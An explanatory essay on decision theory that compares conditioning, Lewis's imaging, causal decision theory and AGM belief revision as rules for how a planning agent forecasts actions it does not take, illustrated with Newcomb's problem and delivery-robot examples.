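# How AI agents should revise their beliefs about consequences of actions they have not taken: Lewis's imaging and AGM revision compared

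## Background: beliefs, actions and two kinds of "if"

An agent that plans, whether a person or a program, chooses among actions by forecasting the result of each. It carries out only one, so the other forecasts concern things that never happen. To make each forecast, the agent assumes that it performs the action and works out what else in its beliefs must change to fit that assumption. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed exact rules for making these changes. In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis published a rule called *imaging*, which shifts probability from some possible situations to others. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of *revision*, known as AGM after their initials, for beliefs that carry no probabilities.

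### Worlds, beliefs and credences

A *possible world* is a complete way things might be. It settles every question the agent can ask, including what the agent itself does. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* (Bonanno 2020) gives this example. Bob, a guest in an Italian hotel, wants a hot shower. He has two taps in front of him, and the right one is marked "c". The hot water comes from either the left tap or the right, and Bob will turn either the left tap or the right, so there are four possible worlds.

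| World | Hot water comes from | Bob turns | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | hot water |
| 2 | left | right | cold water |
| 3 | right | left | cold water |
| 4 | right | right | hot water |

A *proposition* is the set of worlds in which it is true. "Hot water comes from the left tap" is the set of worlds 1 and 2, and "Bob turns the left tap" is the set of worlds 1 and 3. The formalism does not mark turning a tap as something within Bob's power. Any rule for fitting a new proposition into one's beliefs therefore also yields an answer when the proposition is "the agent does A", though that answer may not be a good forecast.

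Bob takes "c" to mean "cold" and concludes that the hot water is on the left. He is wrong, because the letter stands for *caldo*, Italian for "hot". The worlds he still regards as possible are 1 and 2, and his *belief set* contains every sentence true in both of them. It contains "the hot water is on the left" and "either I do not turn the left tap or I get hot water", but no sentence about which tap he will turn, because he has not decided. Belief sets are closed under logical consequence, so whatever follows from sentences in the set is also in it. No actual reasoner has beliefs that are closed in this way, but the idealisation lets us state rules for changing beliefs without also modelling how long the agent takes to think.

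A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An agent's credences in the worlds add up to 1, and its credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the worlds where the proposition is true. If Bob were less sure about the label, he might assign a total of 0.9 to worlds 1 and 2 and a total of 0.1 to the other two.

If an agent believes every sentence whose credence passes some threshold, closure can make its beliefs inconsistent. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, an agent has credence 0.999 that any given ticket will lose. If it believes each of those thousand sentences, closure requires it to believe that every ticket will lose, yet it is certain that one will win. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, acknowledge this problem but still use a threshold as a technical device for comparing rules about credences with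 rules about plain beliefs, a comparison that requires some link of this kind.

### Conditioning and expected utility

An agent uses forecasts to rank its actions, and the standard ranking is by *expected utility*. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent takes that action.

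The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who leaves out that last clause. If he is going to pass the exam, he reasons, studying is wasted effort; if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too; so he had better not study. He has overlooked that studying alters his chance of passing. The sum he needs is

EU(study) = c(pass if study) × u(study and pass) + c(fail if study) × u(study and fail)

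where c stands for credence and u for utility. The formula leaves open how to read the word "if", and most of what follows is about that.

Probability theory offers a ready reading. *Conditioning*, which the literature also calls "conditionalization", raises a proposition A to certainty by the ratio formula

c(X | A) = c(X and A) / c(A), provided that c(A) is greater than zero.

Suppose the student's credences are 0.4 that he studies and passes, 0.1 that he studies and fails, 0.2 that he passes without studying, and 0.3 that he fails without studying. Then:

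c(study) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

c(pass | study) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

c(pass | no study) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

In terms of worlds, he discards every world in which he does not study and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again. Passing remains four times as probable as failing among the worlds where he studies. In a passage that Eva and colleagues quote, Lewis described conditioning as a minimal change in the sense that it makes A certain without distorting the probability ratios among the possibilities that include A.

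If a pass is worth 10 to the student, a fail is worth 0, and studying reduces either value by 1, then on these credences studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7. Not studying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so he should study.

If a student is certain that he will not study, then c(study) = 0. Because of the proviso about zero, the formula gives him no forecast for studying.

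### Learning and supposing

Conditioning is best known as a rule for *learning*, which means coming to accept a proposition as true. An agent that *supposes* A instead asks what is, or would be, the case if A, without changing what it believes. English has two ways of asking someone to suppose something. The standard illustration is based on a pair of sentences that the philosopher Ernest Adams published in 1970 about Lee Harvey Oswald's shooting of President Kennedy in Dallas. In Eva and colleagues' version, if we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since nobody doubts that Kennedy was shot. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

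Adams's sentences were more closely matched than that, as Rott points out in *If Oswald had not killed Kennedy* (2016). Both use "no one else": if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then no one else did; if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, then no one else would have. The first is unjustified and the second is justified, though only the verbs differ.

Someone who accepts the official finding that Oswald acted alone might have credence 0.97 that Oswald shot Kennedy, 0.0299 that somebody else did instead, and 0.0001 that nobody did and the whole affair was staged. Conditioning on "Oswald did not shoot" gives a credence of 0.0299 / 0.03, or about 0.997, that there was another gunman, which is the "didn't" judgement. To reach the "hadn't" judgement, the believer starts from the worlds in which Oswald is the lone gunman, takes away his shot, leaves the rest of the scene as it was, and finds nobody else there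 to fire. Conditioning cannot produce this judgement because it discards those worlds, which hold 0.97 of the credence.

The "hadn't" judgement also depends on what else one believes about the assassination. A person who thinks a second gunman stood ready in case Oswald missed will say that Kennedy would have died anyway. Rott notes that discussions of the example usually take the lone-gunman story for granted, and that in fifty years of polling most Americans did not believe it.

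Grammarians call the "didn't" form indicative and the "hadn't" form subjunctive, but the labels are rough. Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, complains that it is often unclear what the distinction is, and Eva and colleagues concede that grammatical mood does not always match the underlying kind of supposition. They want to separate a shift that follows what the agent would think on finding out that A from a shift that follows what would be true if some local miracle or outside intervention had made A true.

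On this account, supposing something in the "didn't" way means working out what you would believe if you learned it. Bonanno, in *Supposing versus learning*, doubts that supposing and learning match even in this case. His example is a friend who has complained for years about his commute and has just viewed three houses. House A is the nearest to his work, B is the next nearest, and C has other attractions, such as its size. You hear that he has made an offer on one of them, and you guess A. If you are asked to suppose, for the sake of argument, that it was not A, you can keep your view that distance matters most to him and answer B. If a reliable source tells you that it was not A, you may wonder whether you misread him and answer C. Bonanno argues that you look for an explanation when information contradicts your beliefs, whereas a supposition needs none. He also cites an experiment by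 Zhao and colleagues (2012), in which supposing a proposition changed people's probability judgements less than learning it did. The experiment is evidence about how people reason rather than how they should, but it is a reason not to assume that a good rule for learning is also a good rule for forecasting.

### Which "if" a planner needs

Another of Bonanno's examples, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is closer to a case about action. An observer believes that a general judges character better than she does, that he sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. So she believes that the general will not send Jones, and that Jones would run away if he were in battle. If she learns that the general has sent Jones, she will defer to the general's judgment, conclude that Jones is brave, and expect him not to run away.

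Now say she can forge the order. Forging it gives her no evidence of Jones's courage, since the general's judgement played no part, so she should expect Jones to run. For planning, she needs the forecast she got by supposing, and the one she would get by learning that Jones was at the front would mislead her. Conditioning can still give the right forecast if she conditions on "I forge the order" and not merely on "Jones goes into battle".

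A more careful description of the action does not always help. It doesn't if the student's exam tests a talent that studying cannot improve, and talented students happen to be the ones who like to study. Every talented student passes and no other student does. His four credences can stay the same, so conditioning still gives him 0.8 for passing if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. But his credence that he has the talent is 0.6, and nothing he does this evening will change whether he has it. Using 0.6 as the chance of passing for both actions, studying is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−1) = 5 and not studying is worth 6, which reverses the ranking. Conditioning favors studying because it treats evidence of his talent as if it were an effect of studying.

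The main reason to think that a forecast of an untaken action is of the "hadn't" kind is that the agent wants to know what its action would bring about with the rest of the world left as it is, and the table of credences alone does not contain that information. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their theory of choice on the idea that a rational person asks, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. Their approach became known as causal decision theory. Its founders disagreed about much else, including whether there is always a fact about what would have happened. But Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, reviews their texts and finds that all of them either rely on such "would" questions or accept a restatement of their theory in those terms. He quotes James Joyce, one of the later founders, who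 calls decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor".

This claim still needs to be tested. Evidential decision theorists continue to evaluate actions by conditioning, and accept the consequences in cases like the student's. Bonanno objects for a different reason. Following the philosopher Keith DeRose, he holds that someone deciding when to go home thinks "if I leave at four, I will not be stuck in traffic", in the indicative, and that changing this to "if I were to leave" mainly signals that the person may well not leave then. Bonanno adds that a model can treat the sentence as meaning only "either I do not leave at four or I am not stuck in traffic", which requires no comparison between worlds.

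That reading is simple, and it works for Bob and his taps. In worlds 1 and 2, the ones he considers possible, turning the left tap gives hot water and turning the right one gives cold. But it works only because Bonanno assumes that, at the moment of choice, the agent regards every available action as one it might still take. Without that assumption, Bob could be certain that he will turn the left tap, which would leave only world 1. In that world, "either I do not turn the right tap or I get cold water" is true, and so is the same sentence with "hot" in place of "cold", so Bob has two opposite predictions for the right tap and no reason to prefer either.

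Bonanno defends the assumption on the grounds, shared by the philosopher Isaac Levi, that an agent cannot predict its choice while it is still deliberating. He allows, however, that an agent may be quite sure about its *later* choices. A system that plans many steps ahead is often in that position, and may want to know what would follow from a later step that it is certain it will not take. The simpler reading doesn't work in that case, and the agent needs another rule for reaching the worlds it has excluded.

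Imaging and AGM revision are both rules of that sort, but they differ in two ways. Imaging uses numerical credences and moves them world by world, whereas AGM revision uses no numbers and changes the belief state as a whole. When their forecasts disagree, either difference might be the cause. A fair comparison therefore needs two more rules. Conditioning uses numerical credences and changes them as a whole. *Update*, a rule from the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon, uses no numbers and works world by world.

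## Lewis's imaging, and the choice in Newcomb's problem

Lewis devised imaging to study conditional sentences, not for planning. He wanted to know what probability a speaker should give to a sentence such as "if the die lands on an even number, it lands on six". For a fair die, the obvious answer is one third, which is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, proposed that the probability of "if A, C" always equals the conditional probability c(C | A).

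Stalnaker also wanted to cover conditions that the speaker knows to be false, where the ratio formula has no value. He explained the gap in terms of conditional bets, which both sides call off if the condition fails. c(C | A) gives the fair odds for such a bet, but nobody can work out odds for a bet that is certain to be called off. People still hold reasonable opinions about what would have happened under such conditions, for example that Kennedy would very probably have won the 1964 election had he lived.

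### Why conditioning does not match a conditional

In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976, reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*), Lewis proved that no conditional can behave as Stalnaker proposed, except in trivial cases. He assumes that c(A → C) = c(C | A) for every credence function c that gives A a probability above zero, where A → C is the conditional. He then considers a case in which "A and C" and "A and not-C" both have credence above zero.

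1. Condition on C. The result is another credence function, so the supposed equation holds for it too: c(A → C | C) = c(C | A and C) = 1.
2. Condition on not-C instead. By the same reasoning, c(A → C | not-C) = c(C | A and not-C) = 0.
3. The probability of any sentence is its average over the cases C and not-C. So c(A → C) = 1 × c(C) + 0 × c(not-C) = c(C).
4. But c(A → C) was supposed to equal c(C | A). So c(C | A) = c(C).

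This means that A never changes the probability of C. With the die, the probability of a six given an even number, which is one third, would have to equal the probability of a six, which is one sixth. The equation can hold for all credence functions only in a language that lacks three possible sentences, any two of which are incompatible.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that someone could have the credences that result from conditioning on C and from conditioning on not-C. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) accepted the objection that C and not-C are rarely both things a person could learn. He repaired the proof so that it needs only a finite list of mutually exclusive pieces of evidence, one of which the person will receive. He also gave a proof for people who never become completely certain of their evidence and only raise its probability. Van Fraassen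 (2024) still questions whether every credence function that results from conditioning must count as reasonable.

Others keep something like Stalnaker's equation by letting the conditional mean different things to people with different evidence. *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context* (Bacon 2014) shows that a version of this kind is consistent. Lewis had tried another approach in an abandoned textbook of 1969, which Schwarz defends against the proof in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*. The proof does not apply to this approach because the "probabilities" it gives to conditionals do not obey the ordinary laws of probability. Both are serious proposals about language, but neither helps someone who wants a conditional to have a fixed meaning, be true or false at each possible world, and have an ordinary probability. Conditioning cannot supply that probability, so Lewis went on to look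 for another method that could.

### Selection functions and imaging

Stalnaker had already given truth conditions for a conditional of this sort. He used a *selection function* f, which takes a world w and a proposition A and returns f(w, A), the closest world to w in which A is true. If A is already true in w, then f(w, A) is w itself. Stalnaker's conditional, written A > C, is true in w exactly when C is true in f(w, A). As Lewis paraphrases it, the conditional is true if the least drastic revision of the facts that makes A true also makes C true.

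Imaging applies the same function to credences. Every world gives its whole probability to the closest A-world, and worlds where A is already true keep what they have. Using the double stroke that Schwarz (2018), in *Subjunctive conditional probability*, uses for supposing, the rule is

c(C // A) = the sum of c(w) over all worlds w such that C is true in f(w, A).

The link to the conditional follows at once. "C is true in f(w, A)" is the very condition under which A > C is true in w. So the sum runs over the worlds where A > C is true, and

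c(C // A) = c(A > C).

The probability of C after imaging on A is the probability of Stalnaker's "if A, C", provided that A is possible at all.

Lewis uses three equally probable worlds to contrast conditioning with imaging. The proposition A is true in the first and second worlds but not in the third, and the second is the closest A-world to the third. Conditioning on A eliminates the third world and gives the other two a probability of one half each. Imaging on A moves the third world's probability to the second, so the first keeps one third and the second has two thirds.

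The triviality proof fails for imaging at its first step. Suppose C is "the robot stays downstairs" and A is "the robot goes up". Someone who learns C and then supposes A does not remain certain of C, because the robot does not stay downstairs in the closest worlds where it goes up. So after conditioning on C, c(C // A) can be less than 1, and steps 3 and 4 no longer follow.

Lewis also proved that imaging is the only way of revising credences that always gives C, after revision by A, the probability of the conditional "if A, C". Suppose a rule with this property is applied to the credences of a person who is certain that one particular world is actual. For that person every conditional has probability 1 or 0, so after the revision every sentence does too. The revision has therefore put all the probability from the original world on a single world, which is what a selection function does.

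Conditioning and imaging both make A certain, and each arguably changes nothing else unnecessarily. Conditioning preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities that include A, as it did for the student. Imaging avoids, in Lewis's phrase, any "gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds". The two rules cannot both be right for the same task. Lewis held that a person should condition when learning A and use imaging when supposing it, and that the reasons for conditioning on new evidence are also reasons against imaging on it.

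### A robot and a lift

A delivery robot can reach the next floor by a lift or by a ramp. Its control program tends to choose the lift when the battery is low, but the planning part of the program has no reading of the charge. It has these credences:

| | Takes the lift (L) | Takes the ramp (not-L) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Battery full | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Conditioning on L gives

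c(low | L) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

For imaging we need a selection function, and the natural one holds the battery fixed. The closest lift-world to "full and ramp" is "full and lift", and the closest to "low and ramp" is "low and lift". So

c(low // L) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4,

the same as before the robot supposed anything. A technician who reads in the log that the robot took the lift should put the probability of a low battery at 0.75. The robot, working out what the lift would do for it, should use 0.4, because riding in a lift does not drain a battery that was full when the doors opened.

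Choosing between conditioning and imaging can change what the robot does. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 and succeeds only if the battery is full, while taking the lift saves time worth 1 either way. Under conditioning, the lift is worth 0.25 × 10 + 1 = 3.5 and the ramp is worth about 8.3, because c(full | not-L) is 0.5 / 0.6. Under imaging, the lift is worth 0.6 × 10 + 1 = 7 and the ramp is worth 6. A robot that conditions will take the ramp because taking the lift is a sign of a low battery, but the ramp takes longer and adds no charge.

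Lewis called this "managing the news", and in his account of it he works out when it happens. An agent can take or refuse a small good worth g, and it may also suffer an evil that costs e, which its choice does nothing to cause or prevent. An agent that conditions refuses the good whenever

c(evil | take) − c(evil | refuse) > g / e.

For the robot, the good is the saved minute and the evil is the failed delivery. The left side is 0.75 − 0.17, or about 0.58, and the right side is 1/10. Taking the good requires no sacrifice and does not affect the evil, so Lewis thought a theory that recommends refusing the good "stands refuted".

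Some defenders of conditioning reply that the robot's trouble comes from ignorance of itself. The low battery can influence its choice only through some inner state, such as an inclination to take the lift. If the robot could detect this inclination, it would have its evidence about the battery before choosing, and the choice would add none. Conditioning on either route would then give the same probability of a low battery. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the tickle of desire that a human agent might notice. Lewis agreed that it works for an agent with full knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, but he wanted a theory of choice that also covers agents without that knowledge. The robot is a fair example, since its designers may never have given its planner access to the state that drives its choices, and it still has to choose.

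### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the same conflict involves much larger sums, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers. You have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

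| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by conditioning. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected payoffs are

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

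The evidential theorist therefore takes one box, and by a wide margin.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they would bring about. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing you do now will alter that. In Schwarz's treatment of the case, someone who supposes taking one box keeps the actual contents of the opaque box fixed, and does the same when supposing taking both. If p is your credence that the million is there, imaging gives

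One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the probability p that the million is there. If p is 0.5, taking both is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. If you are nearly sure that you will take both boxes and that the predictor foresaw it, p is close to 0.01, and the values are about $11,000 and $10,000.

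The conflict does not require a highly accurate predictor, though some philosophers dismiss the problem because no real one is so good. With g = $1,000 and e = $1,000,000 in Lewis's inequality, conditioning favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Lewis suggested that the most promising way to predict a choice is to build a replica of the chooser, put it in a replica of the situation and watch what it does. Nobody can do that with a person, but anyone who has a copy of a program can run it to predict what the program will choose.

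### Lewis's causal decision theory

*Causal Decision Theory* (1981) starts from the agent's uncertainty about what depends on what, rather than from imaging. Lewis defines a *dependency hypothesis* as a proposition that specifies in full detail how the things the agent cares about depend, or don't depend, on its present actions. In his example, he can brush his cat Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. On one dependency hypothesis, each action would produce a different result, so Lewis has full control over the purring. On another, nothing Lewis does would make Bruce purr. With three possible results for each of three actions, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 hypotheses of this form, some of them very improbable.

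The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, but it cannot affect which one is. So Lewis weights each hypothesis K by the agent's present credence in it:

U(A) = the sum over all K of c(K) × V(A and K)

Here V(A and K) is the value the agent expects if it does A and K is true. The evidential theorist's formula differs in only one place:

V(A) = the sum over all K of c(K | A) × V(A and K)

Only the second formula lets the action count as evidence about K. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the opaque box contains the million whatever you do, and that it is empty whatever you do. Weighting them by p and 1 − p gives the same sums as imaging.

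The agreement is no accident. Replacing value with the probability of some result C, Lewis's formula becomes

c(C // A) = the sum over all K of c(K) × c(C | A and K)

Schwarz shows that this is a form of imaging. Each world's probability moves to the A-worlds in the same dependency hypothesis, in proportion to the credence those A-worlds already have. Because one world's probability may be divided among several A-worlds, this is general imaging, which Gärdenfors, the "G" of AGM, introduced in 1982. Lewis's theory thus uses both rules, since it conditions within each dependency hypothesis and moves no probability between hypotheses.

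Conditioning inside the hypotheses fails when a planning agent is certain that it will not do A. "A and K" then has probability zero for every K, so c(C | A and K) is undefined. This is the same problem that Stalnaker noticed. Imaging with a selection function avoids it, because f(w, A) picks out a world even if the agent gives that world no credence. *The Faulty Signal Problem* objects to Lewis's conditioning for a different reason. It argues that by conditioning at all, Lewis keeps the evidential theorist's picture of the agent as a maker of evidence, whereas the philosopher Howard Sobel's theory, which uses imaging throughout, treats deliberation as supposing.

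Lewis thought that the rival versions of causal decision theory differed little. In *Letters From Long Ago*, Rabinowicz revisits a discussion of this with Lewis and Sobel in the early 1980s. One difference concerns worlds in which the agent already does A. Simple imaging requires those worlds to keep all their probability. Lewis rejected that requirement after Rabinowicz proved it inconsistent with two of Lewis's other assumptions, one being that a world's probability must sometimes be divided among several others. This difference matters only for actions with chancy results. Gallow shows that the main versions rank actions the same way if every world determines what each action would lead to, as the worlds in Newcomb's problem do.

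### Keeping the past fixed

The definition of imaging doesn't refer to time or causes. The advice to take both boxes comes from the selection function chosen, and with a different function, the advice is to take only one box.

Suppose we count worlds as close when they agree on whether the predictor was right. If you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty, the predictor was right, so the closest world in which you take one box is one where it was also right and the box contains the million. If you take both boxes and the predictor was wrong, the closest one-box world is one where it was also wrong and the box is empty. After imaging on "I take one box", the probability of the million is therefore the probability that the predictor was right, which is 0.99. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, the same as by conditioning. In the robot example, an odd selection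 function can do worse than conditioning. If we always choose a low-battery world as the closest lift-world, because the robot usually takes the lift when its battery is low, then c(low // L) = 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9.

People sometimes use conditionals in the way these selection functions describe. Philosophers call this backtracking, because the speaker reasons from an action back to what must have led to it, and then forward again. Lewis imagines being convinced that stroking the cat Bruce has no influence on its purring, but also that he would not stroke Bruce unless he were in a mood that makes the cat purr softly by "emotional telepathy". He could then say, in one sense, that if he stroked Bruce, Bruce would purr softly. That conditional gives him no reason to stroke the cat, and Lewis excluded backtracking conditionals from his dependency hypotheses.

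Lewis also tried to explain closeness in a way that excludes them without mentioning causes. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) he compared worlds by how far they match exactly in particular facts and how far each conforms to the other's laws of nature. Avoiding large, widespread violations of law matters most, then enlarging the region of exact match, then avoiding small, local violations. So the closest world in which you take one box shares the actual world's history until shortly before your choice. Then a tiny breach of the laws, which Lewis called a small miracle, changes your decision, and events follow the laws again from there. The predictor acted before this breach, so the prediction is the same as in the actual world.

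In his earlier paper *Causation* (1973), Lewis explained why he preferred a world with a small miracle to one without. If the laws are deterministic and hold without exception, even the smallest change in the present requires changes all the way back through the past. If you had reached for one box instead of two, all of earlier history would then have been different, which Lewis thought absurd. A small miracle allows your choice to differ while the history before it stays the same.

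For each action, a designer also has to decide when the worlds diverge, because Lewis's "shortly before" doesn't give an exact time. If the world in which the robot lifts diverges from the actual one a second before the motors start, the battery has its actual charge. If it diverges an hour earlier, the robot might have skipped its recharge, so the battery's charge is no longer fixed.

Hajek (2025) argues that relying on similarity between worlds makes implausibly specific conditionals true, and would instead use conditional chances, the objective probability of a result given the action. This change would not affect the reasoning about the boxes. As Schwarz points out, if the opaque box is empty, the chance of getting nothing given that you take only that box is 1, and if the million is there, the chance is 0. The argument for taking both boxes depends on the contents staying the same when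 you suppose a different choice. Similarity between worlds is one way to ensure that, and causal models are another.

### The case for one box

Arif Ahmed defends the evidential side in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He takes up an older argument. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Everyone knows this beforehand, so if the aim is to get as much money as possible, it is odd to recommend taking both boxes.

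James Joyce gives the causalist's answer in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) through an exchange between two people who have faced the problem. Irene left the thousand and is rich. Rachel took it, and Irene asks her why she isn't rich too. Rachel replies that she is not the sort of person the predictor expects to leave the thousand, so the million was never available to her. A thousand dollars was the most she could have got, and she got it. She may envy Irene's situation, but Irene could have had another thousand dollars in that situation.

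The robot example shows why Joyce's answer is persuasive. The lift scores 1 more than the ramp whether the battery is low (1 against 0) or full (11 against 10). But in a group of a hundred robots whose frequencies match the credences above, the forty that take the lift score 3.5 on average and the sixty that take the ramp score about 8.3. The lift robots do worse because most of them have low batteries. Nobody would advise a robot to take the ramp because of these averages, which mix the effect of the choice with the effect of the circumstances in which agents make it. An evidentialist who relies on averages in Newcomb's problem needs to explain why they are a bad guide in the robot's case.

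That answer works less easily for another of Ahmed's cases. You must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suppose you are sure that the laws are deterministic. If we keep the past fixed, the truth of P does not depend on your choice, and Bet 1 is better by $9 either way. But anyone who takes Bet 1 had a past that led her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1 because P is true.

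Under Lewis's closeness, Bet 1 is the better choice here because the closest world in which you choose otherwise has the same past and a small miracle. But you are certain that no miracle will happen. Rachel could explain her poverty by saying that the predictor rewards people of another type. In this case there is no predictor, everyone had the same opportunities, and the loss follows from the terms of the bet. A causalist can either accept the loss or deny that someone who is certain of this much about the past and the laws still has a choice to make, and both replies seem unattractive.

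Holding the past fixed rarely causes trouble in ordinary planning, because the payoffs of an ordinary action do not depend on whether the past determined that the agent would take it. Predictors are a more practical worry when the agent is a program, since other parties can run copies of it. Even so, someone who follows causal decision theory can sometimes get the million. If a designer chooses the program before the predictor examines it, her choice is one of the causes of the prediction. Imaging on "I install a program that takes one box" then raises the probability of the million, with the past fixed in the usual way, so she should install that program. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree here only about what to do once the prediction has been made.

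### The same choice without numbers

AGM revision has neither credences nor a selection function that works from each world. It starts from what the agent plainly believes and, when a new sentence contradicts those beliefs, gives up the ones the agent holds less firmly. Suppose you have made up your mind to take both boxes. You then believe three things:

- you will take both boxes;
- the predictor was right;
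- the opaque box is empty.

If the agent now revises by "I take only the opaque box", it must give up its belief that it takes both boxes. It must also give up either its belief that the predictor was right or its belief that the opaque box is empty, because if the predictor was right about an agent who takes one box, the million is in it.

If you hold the belief about the contents more firmly, you keep it and conclude that the predictor made a mistake. Your forecast is $0 for one box and $1,000 for two, so you take both boxes. If you hold the belief about the predictor more firmly, you conclude that the million is there, your forecast for one box is $1,000,000, and you take one. If you hold the two beliefs equally firmly, you give up both beliefs and can forecast only that taking one box will get you either a million or nothing. The AGM postulates allow all three results.

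Credences do not determine which belief is firmer. Once you are certain that you will take both boxes, "the predictor was right" and "the opaque box is empty" are true in the same worlds among those you still think possible, so each has credence 0.99. The ranking must be supplied separately, as must the selection function in imaging. A causalist can ask you to hold beliefs about what is already in the box more firmly than beliefs about how well predictions match choices. That ranking gives the causal answer as long as you are sure you will take both boxes.

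AGM revision does not give the causal answer if you are still undecided. Say you believe that the predictor was right but have no belief about what you will do. Then you think two worlds are possible: one in which you take one box and find the million, and one in which you take both and get $1,000. Supposing either action contradicts nothing you believe, so AGM revision removes no belief and does not use the ranking. Taking one box looks better by $999,000. If you settle on it for that reason, you come to believe that the million is in the box. Now "I take both boxes" contradicts your beliefs. Under the ranking, you keep the belief about the contents, so your forecast for taking both rises from $1,000 to $1,001,000. All you have learned about the boxes is what you inferred from your own decision.

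## AGM revision, and the action an agent is sure it will not take

A warehouse robot is charging in its dock. Its program sends it out only if the fire alarm sounds, and during an alarm people block the corridor. The alarm is silent, so the robot is certain that it will stay. To plan the delivery of a spare part, however, it has to estimate whether the corridor would be clear if it left. It cannot do this by conditioning, which would require dividing by c(leave), and c(leave) is zero. The better the robot can predict its own behavior, the more actions it rules out and therefore cannot evaluate. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, treats this as one of the most basic.

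Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson designed revision to handle input that contradicts what the agent believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors the connection between belief change and conditional sentences. A legal code contains no probabilities. A legislature that passes a new law must repeal whatever conflicts with it, and often repealing any one of several old laws would be enough. A robot that supposes it leaves its dock has the same kind of choice among its beliefs.

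### The eight postulates

K is the agent's belief set, and Cn(S) is the set of everything that follows logically from a set of sentences S. K + A is the *expansion* of K by A, which adds A and its consequences together with K, and removes nothing. If K contains not-A, then K + A is inconsistent and contains every sentence in the language. K ∗ A is the *revision* of K by A. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno 2024) lists the postulates in this order.

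| | Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closure | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A) | The new belief set contains its own consequences. |
| 2 | Success | A ∈ K ∗ A | The agent accepts the input. |
| 3 | Inclusion | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | The agent adds only what follows from A and its old beliefs. |
| 4 | **Preservation** | If not-A ∉ K, then K ⊆ K ∗ A | If A is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them. |
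| 5 | Consistency | K ∗ A is inconsistent exactly when A is a contradiction | Only an impossible input leads to inconsistent beliefs. |
| 6 | Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| 7 | Superexpansion | K ∗ (A and B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B | Revising by A and B together gives nothing beyond revising by A and then adding B. |
| 8 | Subexpansion | If not-B ∉ K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A and B) | If B is compatible with the result of revising by A, revising by both gives everything that adding B would give. |

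Bonanno compares the AGM postulates with those for update and finds that six of the eight also hold for update. The other two, preservation and postulate 8, are stronger versions of update postulates. Preservation is the distinctive one, because it requires the agent to keep its old beliefs after any input compatible with them, while update requires this only when the agent already believes the input.

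The difference matters before the robot has checked the alarm, when it doesn't know whether it will leave. It believes that it leaves only during an alarm and that an alarm blocks the corridor. "I leave" is compatible with everything it believes, so under the preservation postulate it keeps both beliefs and forecasts a blocked corridor, regardless of how firmly it holds its beliefs.

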